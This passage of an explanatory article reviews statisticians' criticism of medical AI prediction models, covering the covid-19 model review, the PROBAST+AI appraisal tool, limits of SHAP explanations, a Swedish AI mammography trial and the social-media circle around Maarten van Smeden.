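Few doctors ever see such puzzling cases, and the doctors had to work unaided, so the gap might well be smaller in everyday practice. But 65.5 percentage points is far larger than the 0.008 in the heart disease paper, and a gain of that size seems to justify a complicated system.

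The remaining objection is that nobody treated a patient. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, draws a comparison with drugs that work in a test tube but not in people. She cites a study in which chatbots interacting with real people reached the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases. This suggests that high accuracy on prepared cases can disappear when an ordinary person has to supply the information, though it doesn't refute Microsoft's result, which comes from a different system and task.

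A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening also meets this objection, because it studied patients in a real screening programme. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on about 106,000 women whose mammograms were randomly assigned to either radiologists using AI or two radiologists without it. The radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for those without, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in their reading workload, ecancer reported in January 2026. However, the trial compared doctors with and without AI, so it doesn't show that AI outperforms doctors.

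How much the women benefited is less clear. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the true effect could be larger or zero.

The percentages also imply that most of the extra cancers found with AI would not otherwise have appeared between screenings. Suppose the women without AI had 100 cancers, of which screening found 74 and 26 appeared between screenings. In an equally large group with AI, a 12% reduction would leave 23 cancers between screenings, and for the detection rate to be 80.5%, screening must have found about 95. That is 21 more cancers found at screening but only 3 fewer afterwards. Many of the other 18 may be cancers that the radiologists caught years early, which could save lives, but some might never have caused any harm. Longer follow-up is needed to find out how many there are of each.

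## What part do his posts play in methodologists' criticism of medical AI?

The heart disease paper in van Smeden's talk was a single study, but in March 2020 he and Laure Wynants, an epidemiologist at Maastricht University, began assessing hundreds of prediction models. The value of his short announcements of this and later projects depends on what he and his colleagues found and on who follows the links.

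### The covid-19 review

Van Smeden and Wynants led an international team that looked for every model predicting who had covid-19, who was likely to catch it, or how ill a patient would become. They first searched the literature on 13 March 2020. The BMJ accepted their paper 18 days later and published it on 7 April. The team kept updating this "living" review as new studies appeared. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) covered 66 models by its first update. The team rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias and advised against using any of them.

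The final version of the review, from July 2022, covers studies up to 17 February 2021. On 7 March 2025, van Smeden recalled on Bluesky that within a year the team had reviewed more than 700 models, found many to be poor and decided to stop. That number is too high, because Wynants and colleagues counted 731 "new prediction models or validations", and at least 225 of these were tests of existing models. They are sometimes equally imprecise, and call all 606 of their entries on prognosis "models".

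The final version covers those 606 entries on predicting who would catch covid-19 or become seriously ill with it. They consist of 381 new models and 225 external validations, in which researchers tested an existing model in a separate study. The team rated 545 entries at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Of those 29, seven were new models and 22 were validations from one study of 411 patients at a single British centre.

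The most common fault was too small a sample, which affected 67% of the entries. The median new model came from 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome. Researchers had drawn a calibration plot for only 26% of the entries. In a quarter of the entries, the team found a low risk of bias everywhere except in the analysis, so the researchers had collected suitable data but made avoidable statistical mistakes that van Smeden's reminders could have helped them prevent.

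A model at high risk of bias is not necessarily poor. Van Smeden does not make this distinction in his post, but he adds that many external validations later confirmed that many of the models were poor.

Some evidence supports this. In the 22 validations at low risk of bias, the C-index ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. *Regional performance variation in external validation of four prediction models*, which searched the first version of the review for candidate models, found that performance varied by region. A later review, *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation*, found a low risk of bias in only five of the 49 scores it examined in depth and recommended just one, the 4C Mortality Score, for use in clinics.

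Wynants and colleagues called that score promising in an earlier update, but it is not among the eight models they singled out in their final version. So experts can disagree even about the best models.

The worst models are harder to check because researchers have little reason to validate a model that looks hopeless. They also need to know how a model calculates risk, and developers did not publish the equation for 69% of the new models. Some offered a web calculator or a chart instead, but many of these models will probably never be properly tested. Van Smeden may well be right about them, but the later validations can't confirm it.

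### PROBAST+AI

The covid-19 team rated studies with PROBAST, the 2019 predecessor of the tool that van Smeden announced in March 2025. In October 2020, PROBAST's developers surveyed more than 50 of the review's authors about what needed changing. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) presents the updated tool, with van Smeden as last author.

A reviewer using PROBAST+AI follows four steps. Take the twenty patients with a painful leg and the formula that predicts their risk of thrombosis.

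The first step is to state the purpose of the assessment: which patients, model and outcome, and when and where. For example, a family doctor might want to use the model to decide whom to send for a scan.

The second step is to classify the study. Researchers developed the formula at the first hospital and calculated its AUC of 0.81 in the same patients, so 0.81 is its "apparent" performance. The test at the second hospital was an external validation. Splitting or resampling the first hospital's data to test the formula would have been an internal validation.

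In the third step, the reviewer answers 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover the participants, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The reviewer checks whether the patients represent those the doctor will see, whether the researchers recorded the swollen calf without knowing the scan result, and whether the person who read the scan knew about the calf. The reviewer also checks whether the sample was large enough and whether the researchers dealt with overfitting. The formula fails on sample size because only six patients had a thrombosis.

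The reviewer also considers whether the study applies to the family doctor's patients. A well-run hospital study may not, because patients referred to hospital tend to be sicker.

The fourth step is to combine the answers into overall judgements. Moons and colleagues separate the quality of a model's development from the risk of bias in its evaluation more clearly than the 2019 tool did. A badly built model can still be evaluated rigorously, and we can then trust the finding that it predicts badly. Van Smeden makes the same point in his post about the word "validated".

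Two of the questions concern class imbalance correction, the subject of his announcement two months earlier. Reviewers must check whether developers who balanced their data then recalibrated the model, and whether they evaluated it on data they had not balanced.

The treatment of sample size is less convincing. Moons and colleagues warn against confusing bias with imprecision, yet one of their questions on risk of bias is whether the evaluation sample was large enough. A small sample makes results imprecise, not biased. With only three thromboses at the second hospital, the AUC of 0.91 could easily be much too high or much too low, but the small sample doesn't systematically push it in either direction. The covid-19 review has the same problem, because small samples were a common reason for rating external validations at high risk of bias. Some of the 545 bad ratings therefore probably reflect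 imprecise results rather than inflated ones.

PROBAST+AI's companion, TRIPOD+AI, lists what researchers should report. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, hope that complete reports will make models easier to appraise and use. A reviewer can't judge how researchers handled missing data if they never mention it, as was the case for 34% of the entries in the covid-19 review. A system for scoring how well studies follow the list came out in December 2025 (*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025)). Karel Moons, the first author of PROBAST+AI and van Smeden's colleague in Utrecht, was also the principal investigator of a Dutch guideline for AI prediction models in healthcare.

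### What an explanation explains

On 11 August 2025, van Smeden announced a preprint with the question "what can we see when we open the black AI box?" Explainable AI methods are meant to show how a complicated model arrives at its predictions. SHAP, one of the most popular, takes the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction and divides it among the patient's characteristics. If the average is 20% and a patient's risk is 35%, an insulin prescription might account for +12 percentage points, high blood pressure for +5 and age for −2.

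Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, use the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between description, prediction and explanation. Description summarises patterns in data, prediction aims to give accurate risks for new patients, and explanation looks for causes, for example whether a patient's risk would fall if he stopped smoking. Carriero and colleagues argue that explainable AI, despite its name, belongs with description. It can help to show how a model uses the data, but not what a patient can do to lower his risk, which is usually what he wants to know when he asks why it is high.

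To show the difference, they simulated patients with suspected kidney disease. In the simulation, smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Diabetes causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Age increases the risk of kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make people more likely to be in hospital. The researchers trained a model on 20,000 hospital patients, using smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin but not diabetes. In 100,000 new patients, the model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80.

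The SHAP values would have misled anyone looking for causes. Insulin does not cause kidney disease in the simulation, but it appeared to matter most because it acted as a proxy for the missing diagnosis of diabetes. Smoking appeared to matter least because the model already included the patients' blood pressure. Older age appeared to lower the risk.

The result for age is the strangest, but an example shows how it can happen. Suppose 5% of 1,000 younger people and 10% of 1,000 older people have kidney disease, and half of those with the disease are in hospital. Among the others, 2% of the younger people and 20% of the older ones are in hospital for other reasons. The hospital then has 44 younger patients, 25 of them with kidney disease, and 230 older patients, 50 of them with kidney disease. The risk is 57% for a younger patient and 22% for an older one, although older people have twice the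 risk in the population.

A doctor who rejects the model because it "gets age wrong" would reject a prediction that is correct for hospital patients. A doctor could also do serious harm by trusting the model because insulin looks important and then stopping the insulin.

Carriero and colleagues chose the causes themselves, so their simulation shows that such mistakes are possible but doesn't measure how common they are. They also did not test whether doctors or patients read SHAP values as causes. They accept that explanations can be useful for other purposes, such as checking a model or suggesting hypotheses. If a model relies heavily on insulin prescriptions, a hospital would want to know this before changing its prescribing policy.

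The argument applies equally to a logistic regression whose coefficients anyone can read, so a simple model isn't a solution either. Reading every coefficient as a causal effect is a mistake epidemiologists call the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table where such coefficients often appear. Another of van Smeden's papers, *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models*, adds that explanations can create misplaced trust.

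Eight months before the preprint, his Utrecht colleague van Amsterdam (2025) had posted "saliency maps are the new table 2 fallacy". Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model. The post is close to the preprint's argument, but only people who already know both terms will understand it.

### A circle of colleagues

Van Amsterdam was mentioning van Smeden's Bluesky handle by 15 October 2024, a month before van Smeden's earliest surviving post there. A message posted a week later, which van Amsterdam reposted, announced a new list of accounts to follow on medical statistics, data science and AI. The list replaced one from "the bird site" (Twitter), so at least some of the Twitter group moved together.

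The statistician Van Calster (2025) is part of the same circle. He announced the preprint on 32 performance measures nine minutes after van Smeden did, joked that van Smeden had "said it better already", and reposted van Smeden's version. In February 2025, van Smeden praised Richard Riley's group for a paper on uncertainty in predictions. That August, Van Calster posted that risk estimates for individual patients are "HUGELY uncertain", even when the model performs well.

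The $2.5 billion a year that van Smeden called excessive for scientific publishing may have come from a November 2024 repost on Van Calster's page. According to the repost, academics paid $2.5 billion in 2023 to publish open access articles. That estimate covers only six publishers and leaves out subscriptions, so if van Smeden used it, he understated the cost of scientific publishing.

The same people also write the guidelines. Of PROBAST+AI's 28 authors, 21 also co-wrote TRIPOD+AI, including van Smeden, Van Calster, Wynants, Riley and the Oxford statistician Gary Collins. Some of them can influence research more directly as journal editors than through social media. PROBAST+AI's declarations of interest list Collins and Riley as statistical editors at The BMJ, and Moons and Collins as editors in chief of Diagnostic and Prognostic Research. That journal published the final version of Carriero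 and colleagues' paper on explainable AI, which Moons co-wrote, in December 2025.

Such a close group could easily stop hearing criticism. In their surviving posts, its members mostly congratulate one another, and the clearest challenge to van Smeden, about the AUC, survives only in his reply. But the group has collaborated with a researcher whose paper he mocked. Spiros Denaxas, second author of the heart disease paper that van Smeden followed with "HYPE!", is an author of PROBAST+AI and TRIPOD+AI.

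### Has any of this changed practice?

Social media has helped the group do its research. Wynants and colleagues obtained two unpublished covid-19 studies after a call on social media. Moons and colleagues used X to recruit some of the experts who voted on the questions in PROBAST+AI. Recruiting this way was convenient but may have favoured people who already agreed with them. In the last round of voting, 131 of the 299 people invited responded, and sceptics may have been less likely to do so.

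An effect on the people who build models is much harder to find. The last update of the covid-19 review added 499 of its 731 entries, from a search that began in July 2020, where the previous one had ended. By then the team had been warning about poor models for months, yet only seven of the 381 new models had a low risk of bias. Some of the researchers must have started before the first warning, but we would expect a higher number if it had had a quick effect.

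Researchers cited the review, but not always accurately. *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*, a 2021 paper, quotes it as having labelled 50 models "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic". Wynants and colleagues had written "at high risk of bias" and "probably optimistic". These qualifications were lost between two journal articles. People often worry about the same loss in short posts, and it does occur in van Smeden's jokes.

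Reviewers quickly adopted PROBAST+AI. Within about a year of its publication, *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* had applied it to diabetes models. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, from November 2026, used it with ChatGPT's help on the preliminary ratings, which the reviewers then checked themselves.

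Others have used it too mechanically. Moons and colleagues state that a "no" to one question does not automatically mean a high risk of bias, and that reviewers should use their judgement. But *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models* (2025) and *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) treated a single "no" as enough for a high rating. Under this rule, a study with an independent 10% chance of a "no" on each of the 18 evaluation questions has only a 15% chance of avoiding a high rating. Reviewers who apply this rule will keep finding that nearly all studies are bad, even if studies improve.

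*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (January 2026) went back to the 2019 tool. Many of the studies it covered were older than PROBAST+AI and left out details that the newer tool requires, so the reviewers expected a full PROBAST+AI assessment to reflect poor reporting more than actual bias. That decision is sensible, but it means we can't yet use these ratings to tell whether the field has improved since 2025.

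This evidence doesn't separate the effect of van Smeden's posts from that of the papers. A reviewer who uses PROBAST+AI may have found it through his announcement, The BMJ or a colleague. Posts sometimes reach people outside the circle. In August 2022, Collins tweeted the final covid-19 results, including "545 HAD HIGH RISK OF BIAS!", and a day later the tweet appeared beside the paper on a medical website (Links Medicus' *Updated systematic review and critical appraisal* (2022)). Even if most of van Smeden's followers already agree with him, some of them teach, review papers and advise hospitals, and may find a good phrase or a link useful.

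A more serious objection is that his group's criticism may be out of date. Most of it concerns models that estimate a patient's risk from their data, while much of the excitement is now about language models that can discuss a case. A chatbot that lists possible diagnoses has no predicted risks to calibrate, and a hospital that uses one cannot control the size of the training sample.

But many of the questions in PROBAST+AI still make sense. Were the patients representative? Did the people who decided on the correct diagnosis know the model's answers? Were the test cases in the model's training data? The last question is especially important for published cases like the 304 from the New England Journal of Medicine that Microsoft used. Moons and colleagues tell reviewers to complete only the evaluation half of the tool when a study tests an existing model, as a hospital does when it tries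 out a commercial chatbot.
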